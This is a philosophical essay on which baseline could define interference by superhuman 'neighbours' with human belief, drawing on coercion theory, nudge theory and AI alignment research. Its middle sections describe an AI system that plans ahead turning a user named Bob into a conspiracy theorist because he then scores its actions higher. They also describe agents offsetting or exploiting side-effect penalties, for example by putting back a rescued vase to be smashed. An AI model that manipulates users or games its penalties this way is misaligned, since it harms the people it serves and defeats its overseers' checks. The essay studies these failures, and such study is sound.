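After a few generations, the world without the neighbours would also contain different people from the world with them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that if your parents had conceived a child a month earlier or later than they conceived you, that child would have been someone else. He asked how many people could truly say that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. Superhuman neighbours would probably affect when people meet and conceive children at least as much as railways did.

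Suppose a society uses up its resources, and people two centuries later have a lower quality of life as a result. If their lives are still worth living, they cannot complain that the policy made them worse off, since they would never have existed under a different policy. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

A complaint about belief can fail in a similar way. Suppose Mira, born a hundred years after contact, thinks democracy is a mistake and suspects that the neighbours are the reason. The question of what she would have believed if the neighbours had never existed has no answer, because she would almost certainly never have been born. She could instead ask what she would have believed if the neighbours had left on the day she was born. That question makes sense, but she would still have grown up among parents and books that the neighbours had influenced.

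Two comparisons are still possible despite the non-identity problem. People who were alive at contact exist in both worlds, so one can ask what they would have believed without the neighbours. One can also ask what share of humanity, whoever its members were, would have thought democracy a mistake. A rule that protected the beliefs of humanity as a whole could use the second comparison, but a rule that gave each person her own claim could not use it to determine how the neighbours had changed Mira's beliefs.

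### Baselines for coercion

Philosophers who write about coercion have argued over baselines for more than fifty years, because they need one to tell a threat from an offer. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off than they would be in some hypothetical situation, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off. As Kiener explains in *Coercion*, Robert Nozick called this situation the baseline in 1969. Nozick distinguished a statistical baseline, the normally expected course of events, from a moral baseline, the morally required course. A robber who demands "your money or your life" makes a threat by either standard.

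Nozick's best-known example shows that the two baselines can give different answers. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick held that the recipient's preference decides which baseline to use. The slave prefers the morally required course of events, in which nobody beats him, so the proposal is a threat. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman 1981) discusses another of Nozick's cases, in which the recipient prefers the normal course. A drug supplier who usually charges an addict $20 a dose now demands a disagreeable task as well. Morality may require the supplier to sell nothing, but the addict prefers to buy on the usual terms, so the normal course is the baseline and the new demand is a threat.

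The slave example shows a weakness in any statistical baseline for belief. If the neighbours had broadcast propaganda every day for fifty years, the broadcasts would be part of the normal course of events and would already have shifted the baseline. Another day of them would leave people with the beliefs anyone would expect. Nozick's appeal to preference would not reliably correct this, because the propaganda might also have changed which course of events people prefer.

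Harry Frankfurt objected to using the normal course of events as a baseline for a different reason. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than usual, but he has not threatened them. According to the course handout *Coercion* (2026), Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which is what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. This is the closest equivalent to a world without the neighbours. It works well for a robbery because so little has to be subtracted that we can easily tell what would have happened without the robber, which is that the victim would have walked home with her wallet.

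Zimmerman subtracts even less. He asks what the victim could have done if the highwayman had been there but had not made his proposal. Applied to belief, this test would let people assess a single broadcast without imagining a century of different history, but the baseline would still include everything the neighbours had done earlier. Subtracting all of the neighbours' acts, but not the neighbours themselves, gives the inaction policy used in formal models, which has its own problems.

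### What a believer is entitled to

A moralised baseline for belief would be what people would believe if the neighbours treated them as they are entitled to be treated. People may be entitled to honesty, for instance, or to a warning of serious danger. This baseline does not require imagining a world without the neighbours. It can apply to Mira, as long as it concerns how the neighbours have treated her since her birth.

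Wertheimer (1983), in *Legal and Extra-Legal Voluntariness*, defends a moralised test for whether an agreement is involuntary. The person must be under compelling pressure, and it must be wrong to compel her. Someone who hands her money to a gunman meets both conditions. A malpractice plaintiff who sues for $1,000,000 but accepts $200,000 because the other side threatens a long trial may feel that she has no choice, but the other side has done nothing wrong, so her agreement is voluntary. Wertheimer insists that the two conditions be independent, since the test would be circular if compelling someone were wrong simply because it compelled her.

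An analogous test for belief would count influence as interference only if it was wrongful for some reason other than being influence. Anyone who accepts that test can reject premise 2 of the argument against non-interference, because beliefs could then be influenced without being interfered with.

Zimmerman thinks this kind of advantage comes with a serious drawback for moralised accounts of coercion. Socialists and defenders of the market argue about whether low wages coerce workers because both sides think coercion would count against the market. If they must first settle whether the wages are just, a finding of coercion can't help them judge the market. The same objection applies to belief. Someone might try to decide whether the neighbours may argue people out of their religion by asking whether that would be interference. Under a moralised rule, she would first have to work out whether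 it was wrong.

A moralised baseline can also require influence. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a handout on Wertheimer, describes someone who will rescue a drowning man only for $10,000. Compared with leaving him to drown, this is an offer, but if the rescuer has a duty to save him, it is a threat. Similarly, if neighbours know that a bridge is about to collapse and owe people a warning, their silence leaves people with beliefs that differ from the baseline, so a rule of non-interference would require them to speak. It is hard to settle when such duties exist. Anderson (2023), in *Notes to Coercion*, observes that throwing someone overboard would violate that person's rights, but questions whether refusing an easy rescue would.

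### No baseline, or several

An invented town drinks from a contaminated well. Before contact, 90 per cent of its people thought the water was safe. Without the neighbours, a cholera outbreak would have changed most people's minds, and only 30 per cent would still think so. But the neighbours cure every patient overnight and never mention the well, so 85 per cent still trust the water. Suppose that people are entitled to a warning about their water, and that 5 per cent would trust it even after receiving one.

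| Baseline | Share who would think the water safe | Distance from the actual 85 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Before contact | 90 per cent | 5 points |
| A world without the neighbours | 30 per cent | 55 points |
| What people are entitled to | 5 per cent | 80 points |

The neighbours have hardly affected what the town believes about its water if we use the historical baseline, but they have kept most of the town mistaken if we use either of the others. All three figures are well defined here, so the difficulty comes from having too many baselines, which give different results.

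The difficulties above don't prove that there is no baseline. The non-identity problem rules out one comparison for people born after contact. The indeterminacy of counterfactuals matters most for beliefs that could easily have been different. Shifting baselines make past beliefs hard to remember but don't change what they were. Rejecting non-interference for lack of a baseline would require the stronger claim that no candidate is good enough for any purpose.

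Measuring conduct against every possible alternative would be a mistake, because all conduct would then interfere with belief. The neighbours could nearly always have done something else that would have led someone to believe something different. Robert Hale, an American lawyer and economist, applied a similarly loose standard to coercion. He argued in 1923 that markets are coercive throughout, because the state enforces the property rights behind them. *Are Markets Coercive?* replies that, by the same logic, a person who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the patient who needs it. One can avoid such a loose standard for interference by choosing a relevant alternative and defending the choice.

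Coercion theorists disagree about the baseline, but they have not concluded that coercion never happens. Anderson reports that Wertheimer considered several baselines useful, depending on the question, but thinks Wertheimer's own analysis requires a moralised baseline for questions about wrongdoing and responsibility. Other theorists use no baseline. Kiener cites an account on which one person coerces another by using a significant difference in power to constrain what the other can do. An account of interference could likewise start from the neighbours' power over human beliefs, but it would still need a criterion for which uses of that power count as interference.

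Sometimes the baselines agree. Suppose the neighbours used lies to convince nearly everyone that their critics were insane. That would move people away from what they believed before contact, from what they would have believed in any nearby world without the neighbours, and from what they are entitled to believe. A rule of non-interference can therefore forbid this campaign under any of the three baselines, even if people never agree about the well.

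## Doing nothing as the baseline

A day on which the neighbours do nothing seems much easier to imagine than a century without them. The inaction baseline is what people would have come to believe if the neighbours had been present but had not acted. Researchers who study the side effects of AI systems often measure them against a baseline of this kind. The baseline also gives a rule of non-interference a definite requirement. If influence means a departure from what would have happened under inaction, then neighbours who do nothing have no influence, and premise 3 of the argument against non-interference is false by definition.

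### A model in which the person can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* states the comparison mathematically. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. The model consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the agent, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that scores what happens. Because the reward function never changes, the model cannot represent someone whose wants change.

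Carroll and colleagues therefore add a second kind of state, θ, which they call the person's cognitive state. It includes anything that affects how she evaluates what the system does, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The model now gives the joint probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so an action a can change the person as well as the world. The result is a dynamic-reward Markov decision process.

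To define influence, they assume that one of the available actions is to do nothing. The inaction policy, π_noop, takes this action at every step. People still change under it, because they grow older and talk to each other. The probabilities of all the sequences of cognitive states that might follow, θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, make up what Carroll and colleagues call the "natural reward evolution". A policy π influences the person if it gives those sequences different probabilities:

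P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π_noop)

This definition does not depend on the system's aims. Carroll and colleagues mean it to cover accidental side effects, so even a system that acted at random would count as influencing a person if its actions changed how she was likely to develop.

They are less sure that a change of belief should count as a change of reward function. If someone likes a system's behaviour less only because she has learned a new fact, it seems odd to them to say that her reward function has changed, and they see value in modelling beliefs separately. They include beliefs in θ because existing methods for learning what people want cannot separate beliefs from reward functions. This doubt matters little for a rule about belief, since the definition would work the same way if θ stood for a person's beliefs alone.

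A more serious difficulty is that the definition compares only probabilities. Suppose Ann, left alone, has an even chance of losing her faith this year. The neighbours toss a coin. If it lands heads, they argue her out of her faith, and if tails, they strengthen it. If they always succeed, her chance of losing her faith is still one half, so by this definition they have not influenced her, although they decided the outcome either way. A stricter definition could compare what Ann ends up believing with what she would have believed if left alone. But if her chance really was even, there may be no fact about whether she would have kept her faith.

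The definition also doesn't measure the size of an influence. Raising Ann's chance of losing her faith from 0.5 to 0.501 counts as influence, just as raising it to 1 does.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

In the main example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, an AI system can, at each step, either show a man called Bob conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob gives doing nothing a score of 10 and showing the content a score of −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives doing nothing −100 and showing the content 100. In either state, Bob wants the system to follow his current preferences even if he switches to the other state.

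If the system does nothing, Bob stays natural at every step with probability 1. Showing him the content makes a different sequence certain, so it influences him by the definition above. Whether the system has an incentive to show it depends on how its designers add up Bob's scores.

One obvious method is to score each step by Bob's view at the time. Over a single step, doing nothing earns 10 and conspiracy content earns −100. Over two steps, doing nothing earns 20, while the content earns −100 and then 100, a total of 0. Over three steps the totals are 30 and 100, and the gap widens by 90 with each further step. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. It does so only because Bob gives higher scores once he is converted.

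Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple deterministic models with two cognitive states, where the change from one to the other is irreversible. If the changed person would give clearly higher scores on average in the long run, this method of scoring rewards influence once the system plans far enough ahead. Permanent neighbours have good reason to plan far ahead. Making them short-sighted would not reliably prevent influence, because some of it is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, gains attention at once, even though it loses trust later.

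### Eight ways to score a changing person

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose evaluation counts. The objectives give the following results for Bob when the system plans at least three steps ahead.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What the system does to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step | Always shows him conspiracies |
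| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | Always shows him conspiracies |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | Nothing if he starts natural; always shows him conspiracies if he starts as a conspiracy theorist |
| Natural-shifts reward | Bob as he would have been at each step under inaction | Nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step, with every influencing policy ruled out | Nothing |
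| Myopic reward | Bob as he is now, with the future ignored | Nothing while he is natural; shows him conspiracies while he is a conspiracy theorist |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that the designers choose | Depends on their choice |
| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state Bob could reach | Nothing |

Natural-shifts reward scores what the system does by the standards Bob would have had if the system had done nothing, so the system gains nothing by changing his standards. But it may still change him for other reasons. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about a man called Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even though it would not make him happy. Left alone, Derek keeps the ambition and never acts on it. With that ambition, he would rate a life of poetry highly, so a system using natural-shifts reward pushes him into one. Once he is a poet he hates it, and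 each further step is worth −10 by his standards at the time.

Something similar could happen with belief. People who had never heard an argument against their religion might want their neighbours to answer every question honestly. Neighbours who judged their own conduct by those people's original standards would answer, and the answers might end the religion. The baseline would determine whose wishes counted but would not protect those people's beliefs.

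### When only inaction is allowed

Constrained real-time reward closes this gap by ruling out any policy that influences the person. Every sequence of the person's cognitive states must be exactly as likely as it would be if the system did nothing. Within that limit, the system may do whatever the person likes best at each step. In most of the examples in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, doing nothing is the only optimal policy under this constraint.

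The examples are simple, and Bob's system has only one other action, which always changes him, but there is a general reason to expect this result. An action that matters to someone usually gives her something to notice, enjoy or remember, and any of these can alter her cognitive state. The constraint requires exact equality, so an assistant might be allowed to water her garden only if she would never find out. It rules out a helpful act that makes her slightly more optimistic as well as a campaign of lies.

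Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows some influence. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every cognitive state the person could reach would score it at least as highly as inaction. Among such policies, ParetoUD selects one for which no alternative scores higher by one cognitive state's standards without scoring lower by another's. In Bob's case, only inaction qualifies. Natural Bob scores each step of conspiracy content 110 points lower than a step of inaction, so even one such step rules a policy out.

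Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, predict that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real situations. They also treat inaction as always acceptable under ParetoUD, which is slightly too strong. Inaction always counts as unambiguously desirable, since the test compares it with itself, but ParetoUD can still recommend a better policy instead. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The system can get him to drink two by making him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three. ParetoUD recommends this because all of Charlie's possible selves prefer that result to his drinking only one.

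Charlie's case matters for belief because the system changes what he thinks by frightening him. Carroll and colleagues mark the outcome as hard to assess. If a rule allowed any influence that all of a person's possible selves would welcome, it might therefore allow methods that many people would want a non-interference rule to forbid.

They also show that no formula of this kind can separate good influence from bad in every case. Diana is tired and lying on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. When tired, she gives being left alone a score of 10 and a nudge −100. When energised, she gives them −100 and 100. Bob's scores are the same, so anyone who wants the system to leave Bob alone but get Diana off the sofa needs information that the model does not contain. Comparing with inaction can show that both have been influenced, but not whether either influence was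 acceptable.

### Three baselines from work on side effects

Carroll and colleagues took the idea of a null action from earlier work on side effects, where the problem is to stop a robot from breaking vases while it does something else. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the robot's reward at each step. The penalty depends on how far the world has moved from a baseline state. They compare three choices of baseline:

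- The *starting state* is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had acted as it did until the previous step and then done nothing.

They tested these in small simulated grids. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry restaurant customer, and the agent can reach its goal square just as quickly without touching the food. With the starting state as baseline, two of the three ways they measured distance led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because the customer's eating it would be irreversible. The historical baseline is this starting-state baseline applied to belief. Under it, the neighbours would have had to hide the ocean-floor evidence from geologists.

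The inaction baseline avoids this, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. It fails in another grid, where a vase is about to fall off a belt and the agent earns a reward for removing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. With several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. The penalty introduced this problem, since an agent without one scored 0.98 on their scale, where 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 is offsetting.

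Imagine a forest village where people eat a poisonous mushroom that they think is safe. The neighbours' task is to end a wave of poisonings, and they do it by explaining the danger. If they had done nothing, most villagers would still trust the mushroom. Under the inaction baseline, the villagers' new knowledge therefore counts as influence for as long as it lasts, and once the poisonings stop, the neighbours can offset that influence by persuading everyone that the mushroom is safe after all. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this work, explains more generally that under this baseline, an agent that has already made a difference should reverse it as far as possible, whatever harm the reversal does.

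### Yesterday's influence in today's baseline

The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to offset. The day after the lesson, the villagers would go on knowing about the mushroom if the neighbours said nothing more, so silence no longer departs from the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues found that every version of the penalty performed well with this baseline in the vase grid. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses it, partly because it guarantees no penalty for inaction.

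But the stepwise baseline treats lies the same way as lessons. If the neighbours tell the villagers on Monday that a harmless mushroom is poisonous, by Tuesday the false belief is part of the baseline. Keeping quiet on Tuesday counts as no influence, while admitting the lie would change what people believe, so it counts as new influence. The neighbours would be held responsible for Monday's lie, but they would have no reason to correct it and some reason not to.

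*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) identifies this as a general dilemma. Some offsetting is desirable. For example, an agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it afterwards, in case the wind knocks over a vase indoors. The paper observes that existing baselines either allow both good and bad offsetting or remove the incentive for both, and concludes that the field needs a new one. For the village, a baseline would have to encourage the neighbours to retract the lie but not the lesson. One obvious difference is that the lesson was true, but none of the three baselines takes truth into account.

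Small changes can also accumulate. Suppose the neighbours change the mind of one townsperson in every thousand each day. A stepwise comparison shows a difference of 0.1 percentage points each day, but after 500 days they have changed the minds of half the town. Adding up the daily differences would give all 50 points. Krakovna and colleagues' penalty works in roughly this way, since it applies to each change once, when the agent makes it. But the neighbours would not violate a rule that only prohibited large changes within a day. Such a rule is designed to reset its baseline every day, whereas Pauly's baselines shifted once a generation.

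Delayed effects cause another problem. If an agent puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, so comparing that outcome with doing nothing shows no harm. By the time the vase breaks, the baseline already includes the vase on the belt, so the breakage doesn't count as a departure from it. The same happens if the neighbours found a school. Nobody believes anything new the next day, and twenty years later the school would still be there if the neighbours did nothing that day, so it is part of the baseline.

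Krakovna and colleagues handle delayed effects with *inaction rollouts*. When the agent acts, the method forecasts what will happen if the agent does nothing from then on, and what would have happened if it had also done nothing at that step. The method then penalises the agent for the difference. For the school, this means comparing two forecasts of the town's beliefs over several decades. Krakovna and colleagues could make such comparisons because they gave their agents a perfect model of a tiny world, but nobody has such a model of a town. Delayed effects therefore weaken the appeal of doing nothing as a baseline, which seemed to require imagining only one quiet day rather than decades.

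These forecasts start from the present, with the neighbours already there, so nobody has to explain why the neighbours never existed. But small differences still grow. Lindner and colleagues point out that in a chaotic environment, the world after almost any action will differ greatly from the world after inaction. A strong penalty then stops the agent from acting at all, while a weak one may allow real harm. The problem gets worse as the agent predicts the consequences of its actions in more detail. A human teacher who opens a school foresees that some children will learn to read. Superhuman neighbours who opened one might also foresee two marriages, a schism in the local church and a lost election, and would have to count them all.

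Lindner and colleagues argue for better ways of deciding which differences matter, rather than for making agents worse at prediction, because agents need to predict well to avoid side effects. An agent does nothing wrong if it slightly changes the weather by walking about, but it does if it causes a hurricane. Drawing that distinction requires some view of which effects are bad, which a baseline does not provide.

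### Silence without a penalty

Both inaction baselines treat silence as having no influence, although the neighbours' silence about a flood can lower the town's estimate of the danger. The formal model does this by definition, because its natural reward evolution includes whatever people conclude from the neighbours' inaction and from knowing that the neighbours exist.

In 2017, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed an early version of the inaction baseline, which they defined as the state of the world if nobody had ever deployed the agent. Krakovna and colleagues define the baseline using an agent that is present but always takes the null action. Lindner and colleagues note that the two differ, since an agent's mere presence can have an influence. The difference hardly matters for a cleaning robot, but it could be enormous for superhuman neighbours, because people who live beside silent superhuman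 minds may give up on science, start worshipping them or spend their lives trying to get an answer.

A defender of the inaction baseline can accept this. A rule of non-interference governs how the neighbours act, and once they have settled permanently they can no longer choose to be absent, so it may be reasonable to leave out the effects of their presence. But the resulting baseline is free only of the influence of their actions. Premise 3 is false on this baseline only if "influence" excludes the effects of presence, and it is still true in the broader sense that includes them.

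Treating silence as having no influence also favours silence when it does the most harm. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which presents a simulated environment for studying side effects, warns that the stepwise baseline may encourage agents to do nothing when safety requires them to act. Neighbours who know that a bridge is about to collapse would not be penalised for keeping quiet, but might be penalised for warning people.

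### When there is no null action

All these definitions need a null action, and Carroll and colleagues defend the assumption that one exists. They admit that it is hard to say what inaction would be in practice, but think the idea still helps in analysing AI systems theoretically. They add that caution about influence matters even more where inaction is especially hard to define. Their defence of using the idea in theory is fair, but their advice to be cautious gives limited guidance, because caution usually means doing less, and it is unclear what doing less would be in these settings.

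One of Carroll and colleagues' own examples shows the difficulty. A recommender must show a user either news or clickbait, so it has no way to do nothing. They treat showing news as the null action, reasoning that a site ranking posts by readers' votes would probably show news by default, but they call the choice somewhat arbitrary. If they had chosen clickbait instead, showing news would have counted as influence.

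Krakovna and colleagues define the null action as having the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Suppose superhuman neighbours generate a city's electricity, translate its foreign news and answer most of its residents' questions. If they switched themselves off, the lights would go out and nobody would know why. People would quickly form new beliefs about how much they depended on the neighbours and whether the neighbours were angry with them. If this is the baseline, the natural course of belief is that of a city in crisis, and the neighbours count as influencing beliefs every day they supply power as usual. The same could be true of most of what they do.

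This baseline would also leave too much unpenalised. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. The agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats, because that makes no difference compared with a crash. Similarly, if a day without power would convince 90 per cent of the city that its human engineers were useless, the neighbours could use propaganda to convince the same share without departing from the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that following the road would be a better null action for the car, but say that this is hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a safe default policy, which would take time and might not always be feasible.

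Another option is to define inaction as producing no output. *Low impact agency* gives an empty string of text as an example. The neighbours could keep the power on and stop answering questions, but a person who asks whether a vaccine is safe and gets no reply may well conclude that it isn't.

Doing nothing could instead mean carrying on as usual. This avoids the crisis but has the same defect as Nozick's statistical baseline. If the neighbours had slanted their translations for ten years, a faithful one would count as influence.

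Another possible baseline is to let humans take over. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal that Kosoy made in 2021 for agents that can hand any decision to a human. The proposal's standard for judging performance is an agent that always does so. To adapt this to influence, one could ask what people would believe if the neighbours handed each task to humans. This works well as long as there are people who can do the task. But if the neighbours did all the translating for a century, few people might know a foreign language, and those who did would probably have learned it from the neighbours.

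Each of these definitions gives the rule some content, and they may give nearly the same result in a case such as a recommender added to an existing website. For the city their results differ widely, and the model provides no way to choose between them. Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave the choice open. They compare a system's effect on preferences with that of a reference policy, and set a limit on how far the two may diverge. They suggest that the reference might be minimal intervention in some settings, but a human tutor in education. They also warn that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's preferences are already developing in harmful ways, as in addiction.

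Kanwal and Tran do not use an inaction baseline for belief. Their model separates beliefs from preferences and requires that the expected error in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences not increase from one step to the next. This standard distinguishes the village's true lesson from the lie. It can also require influence, because people left to themselves sometimes become more mistaken, and the system would then have to correct them. Kanwal and Tran apply the standard only to factual error, so it does not protect moral beliefs. If the existence of God is a factual question, the standard would also allow the neighbours to argue humanity out of whichever answer is wrong.

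## The argument that influence cannot be avoided

A recommender that must show its user either news or clickbait cannot choose to do nothing. The same is true of someone who has to lay out food, an example the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used in a well-known argument. Their article *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003) imagines the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that customers' choices depend on the order of the dishes. Their book *Nudge* (2008) moves the example to a school system, where Carolyn, the director of food services, decides how the cafeterias display the same dishes. She could arrange them at random, or she could try to raise profits, do what she thinks best for the students, or match what the students would choose on their own.

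Thaler and Sunstein think she should arrange the food for the students' benefit. Their argument can take the following form:

1. Carolyn has to display the food in some order.
2. Any order will affect what the students eat.
3. So she cannot avoid influencing what they eat.
4. Nobody acts wrongly merely by doing something unavoidable.
5. So influencing the students through the display is not wrong in itself.
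6. If she has to influence them somehow, she should do it in the way that leaves them best off by their own lights.
7. So she should choose the display that leaves them best off by their own lights.

Kniess (2021), in *Libertarian Paternalism and the Problem of Preference Architecture*, points out that the argument combines two arguments. Lines 1 to 5 show at most that influence is permissible. Line 6 adds the view that whoever is in charge should promote people's welfare, and the recommendation in line 7 depends on that view.

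Thaler and Sunstein's main real-world example is the 401(k), an American workplace retirement plan. Employers can ask employees to sign up, or enrol them automatically and let them opt out. In one study they cite, automatic enrolment raised initial participation from 49 to 86 per cent. They argue that an employer who tries to stay neutral by making every employee choose still affects enrolment, because more people enrol than when asked to sign up and fewer than when enrolled automatically. Many employees would also rather not have to choose. Thaler and Sunstein add that no law of nature sets the saving rate at zero for people who have expressed no view.

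Thaler and Sunstein in effect deny that there is a baseline. None of the three policies reveals what employees would have done without influence, so an employer cannot meddle more by picking one than by picking another. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that "in an important respect, the anti-paternalistic position is incoherent". On the incoherence view, the same objection applies to non-interference with belief, but it shows only that the rule has no content. Thaler and Sunstein also recommend deliberate influence, and that recommendation depends on line 6.

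### Weather, custom and markets

In *Nudging and Choice Architecture*, Sunstein (2015) says that nudges come not only from people who arrange choices but also from nature, the weather, customs, traditions and the invisible hand of the market. A companion essay, *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* (2015), adds that people always exercise their agency within some choice architecture. Sunstein therefore thinks it is pointless to object to nudging in general, though he accepts objections to particular nudges. In *The Ethics of Nudging* (Verfassungsblog, 2015), he gives the example of a rule that counts every voter as a supporter of the incumbent unless the voter says otherwise.

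Counting the weather as a nudge makes it easier to show that nudging is inevitable, but harder to draw a moral conclusion from that. A storm may drive a traveller into a church, where he finds religion. If a priest had produced the storm for that purpose, he could not defend himself by saying that storms happen anyway. Customs and markets fall between the weather and deliberate influence. Nobody designs a whole market, but much of what looks like its influence comes from individual sellers, such as shopkeepers who arrange their windows to attract customers.

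### Four claims about what is inevitable

Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, complain that defenders of nudging treat several different claims as almost interchangeable. The table compares these claims by showing what Carolyn could do to avoid whatever each one holds to be inevitable.

| What is supposedly inevitable | What it involves | How Carolyn could avoid it |
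|---|---|---|
| Influence from surroundings | The setting affects what people choose | She could not |
| Choice architecture | Someone arranges the setting knowing how it will affect behaviour | Leave the display to staff who know nothing about its effects |
| Nudging | The arrangement steers people but leaves their options and incentives alone | Stop selling desserts, or charge more for them |
| Paternalism | The arrangement aims to benefit the people it steers | Arrange the food for profit |

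Only influence from surroundings is plainly inevitable, and critics of nudging do not deny it. The other three kinds require knowledge, restraint or a particular aim, and Carolyn may lack any of these. Ivanković and Moles make an exception for choice architecture when the person in charge can reliably predict the effects of every arrangement, including the one she would leave in place.

Thaler and Sunstein's wording shows how the claims get confused. They define a policy as paternalistic if someone selects it with the goal of influencing people's choices for their benefit. But when they say that paternalism is often unavoidable, they describe it as "effects on individual choices". A director who wants only to save money still affects choices without having that goal, so the argument shows only that the effects are unavoidable.

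An essay in Cato Unbound finds some irony in Sunstein and Thaler urging readers to stop asking whether to be paternalistic and ask only how, since psychologists have found that people tend to accept a question as it is put to them. Readers who accept that framing may not notice that they could still answer "not at all".

### Influence by design

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch accept that the position of the dishes would affect some students however anyone arranged them, and that shaping people's choices must be permissible when it is unavoidable. But in a 2010 article, which Collins (2018) quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, they insist that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another". Their example is a government that flashes the words "Brush your teeth!" during television programmes, too briefly for viewers to notice. They think that this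 message, if it works, may threaten liberty, in a broad sense, more than a fine for not wearing a seat belt does. A driver who puts on her belt to avoid the fine still makes up her own mind, although her options are worse.

Other critics stress that design is avoidable. Till Grüne-Yanoff argues in *Old wine in new casks* (2012) that libertarian paternalism limits freedom without a justification that liberals can accept. He also observes that a government can decide that improving people's welfare through such designs is not its role. T. M. Wilkinson (2013), whom Ivanković and Moles quote, suggests choosing the layout at random, so that nobody is under anyone else's control.

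These critics can accept everything up to line 5, provided that "influencing" there means only having an effect. But according to line 7, Carolyn should design the display around its effects, which she could decline to do. She can therefore defend the influence, but not the design, by saying that she had no alternative.

Grill (2014), in *Expanding the Nudge*, defends nudging but concedes that a city can choose a park's design for its beauty and cost alone, even if it foresees that a Zen garden will encourage meditation and open lawns will encourage sport. Grill denies, however, that the intention to influence people makes a design worse. Nobody would object if someone choosing between two warning signs for a power station picked the one more likely to make people careful. This example is not quite fair to Hausman and Welch, who do not object to telling people about danger. Grill's better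 example is a park designer who chooses yellow bins because people drop less litter when bins are yellow. The colour gives nobody a reason to be tidy, yet the influence seems harmless.

Grill replaces the claim that nudging is unavoidable with the claim that no arrangement of a place people have built is morally neutral. If Carolyn could change the display without giving anything up, she would have to justify keeping it as much as changing it. This position is more defensible than Thaler and Sunstein's because it holds even if a designer could ignore the effects on behaviour.

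The objection to design also suggests how a rule of non-interference could have content without an uninfluenced baseline. Hausman and Welch admit that even an honest argument may succeed partly because of the speaker's smile or air of authority, but they still see a great difference in aim and attitude between offering someone valid arguments and exploiting their inattention. The reply from motive applies the same distinction to belief. If the neighbours moved their installations uphill, the town would raise its estimate of the chance of a flood by the same amount whether they did it to stay dry or to frighten the town, but they would have interfered only if they meant to frighten it.

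### Reflection and limited attention

Line 2 is also weaker than it seems. Sunstein and Thaler's longer article, *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003), gives the example of a risky operation, which patients are far more likely to agree to if they hear that 90 per cent of those who have it are alive after five years than if they hear that 10 per cent are dead. Doctors respond to the wording too. Gregory Mitchell argued in 2005 that such effects are inevitable only as long as people remain subject to them. Just asking people to give reasons for their choices can weaken the effect of describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss.

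Ivanković and Moles reply with the case of Jeff, a student in his final year of school. Carolyn puts up posters about how a cafeteria influences its customers, and her staff encourage students to think about what they choose. Jeff takes the advice for a while. Then he becomes busy with his exams and his friends, the posters lose their novelty, and the position of the food starts to affect his choices again. Even if he stayed alert, other places would need the same attention, and he could not reflect carefully in all of them.

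Mitchell is right that no particular influence of this kind has to succeed. The reply shows only that people cannot resist all of them at once. If someone meets two hundred arranged choices a day and has time to think hard about ten, she can protect any ten she chooses. With superhuman neighbours, there may be many more than two hundred. Thinking hard would also give little protection against influence that works through good evidence, such as the installations on the hill.

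### When the arrangement shapes what people want

Under line 6, Carolyn should judge a display by whether it makes students better off by their own standards. *Nudge* adopts this test, which is meant to keep planners from imposing their own values. Kniess objects that surroundings influence people's ends as well as how they pursue them. Hiding the burgers in a cafeteria for one day won't change students' taste for them. But if a law makes the arrangement permanent, some students will never know another, and their tastes are likely to adapt over the years. Kniess calls this the problem of preference architecture.

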